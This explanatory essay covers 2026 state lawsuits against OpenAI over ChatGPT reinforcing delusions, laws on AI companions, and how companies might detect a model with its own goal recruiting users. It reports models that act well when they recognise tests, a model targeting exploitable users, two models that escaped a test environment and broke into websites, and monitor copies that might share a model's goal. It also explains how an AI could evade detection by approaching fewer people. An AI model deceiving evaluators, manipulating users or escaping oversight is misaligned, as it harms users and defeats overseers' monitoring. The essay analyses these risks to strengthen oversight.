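The letter could not force the companies to do anything. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misleads the public about its safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance and want it to give up profits from young users who came to harm. No court has ruled on the allegations. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that no system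 can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that it wants rules for the whole industry.

Most of the eight states' demands would make ChatGPT less flattering and more open about its risks. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the suits also seek to restrict work on AI that can improve itself unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. This is the only demand that addresses the goals an AI might have, and it would be very hard to meet because no test can yet establish whether an AI is aligned.

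New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 has required much the same since January 2026. Both laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so they would do little for someone whose delusion involves neither, such as a belief that they have broken modern cryptography. California's newer Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, was sponsored by Common Sense Media and endorsed by OpenAI, and takes effect in July 2027. It covers crisis referrals, checks on users' ages and parental alerts, though the alerts would not have helped Gavalas, who was 36.

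British Columbia's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

### If the AI itself were steering the user

Training a model not to reinforce delusions takes away one way it can gain influence over people, but it doesn't remove any goal the model might have. A model with a goal of its own might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. *DelusionEval* may accidentally give models a clue that they are being tested. To protect users' privacy, the researchers' software replaced real names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat.

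A model could escape detection without recognising that it was being tested. *DelusionEval* assesses one reply at a time and never lets the tested model lead the conversation, so it could not reveal a plan that develops over fifty messages. In Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiment, standard tests also failed to detect that the model was targeting exploitable users, although there was no sign that it was trying to hide this.

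A model trained never to endorse a delusion could still hire people or appeal to supporters of AI rights. But if the training worked in real use as well as in tests, the AI would have more difficulty recruiting people for plainly harmful tasks.

The filters have a similar gap. OpenAI's published description mainly covers users who break the rules, and someone who rents an office at a chatbot's request breaks none. Some of the detectors are also AI models, and if a company used copies of a model to monitor that same model, the copies might share its goal. OpenAI doesn't say which models do this work, so it is unclear how serious the problem is. In September 2026 the company disclosed more cases of misbehaviour by its models, after an earlier incident in which two of them escaped a test environment and broke into several websites. It said the industry had not solved "alignment and monitoring"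 well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm and put pressure on the company rather than the AI. A recall, by contrast, withdraws the model from the company's servers and so cuts it off from all its users at once, whatever its goals. The attorneys general were therefore right to ask for recall plans, although OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in August 2025 suggests that some users would fight a recall.

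Nobody can recall a downloaded model, it has no central filter or reviewer, and its users can remove much of its safety training. The downloadable Qwen models discouraged self-harm less often than any of the company-run models in the table. But running on separate computers would also hamper a model trying to recruit people, because its copies would first have to find one another. A downloaded model might therefore steer one devoted person without anyone noticing, but it could not easily choose the best candidates from hundreds of millions of users.

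### What one company can see

An AI that can choose among hundreds of millions of users is almost certainly running on a company's servers, and the company can read what it writes. The company can therefore check whether the AI is making related requests of people who have never met, a pattern that would be hard to explain as drift in individual conversations.

Something similar has happened with human organisers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that one user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that revealed a much larger covert campaign. A careful AI would avoid writing about its campaign like this, but if it recruits through chat, it still has to put its requests into words somewhere.

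The more people an AI approaches, the more likely it is to be detected. Suppose a company's checks have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching each recruitment attempt, independent of the others.

| People approached | Chance that the company catches at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 80,000 | Practically certain |

Discovering a single request could expose the others, because the company could then search its other conversations for similar ones. An AI that could pick out the right eight people in advance would run a much lower risk of being discovered.

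Such a search could also intrude less on users' privacy than the search for violent users, because it could focus on the chatbot's messages. Software could flag messages in which the chatbot, without being asked, tells someone to go somewhere, move money or approach a particular person. It would also flag a lot of harmless travel advice, and reviewers would still have to read some private conversations to interpret the results. OpenAI says it looks for patterns over time and for other accounts belonging to a banned user, but its published description doesn't mention comparing what ChatGPT asks of unrelated people.

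Friends and relatives can notice things that no company can, such as a man leaving home with knives and tactical gear. Friends got Tan to hospital after ChatGPT had made him worse. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. This might help even against an AI with a goal of its own, since the contact is outside the conversation. But the user has to name someone first, and a chatbot trying to isolate its user could advise against doing so.
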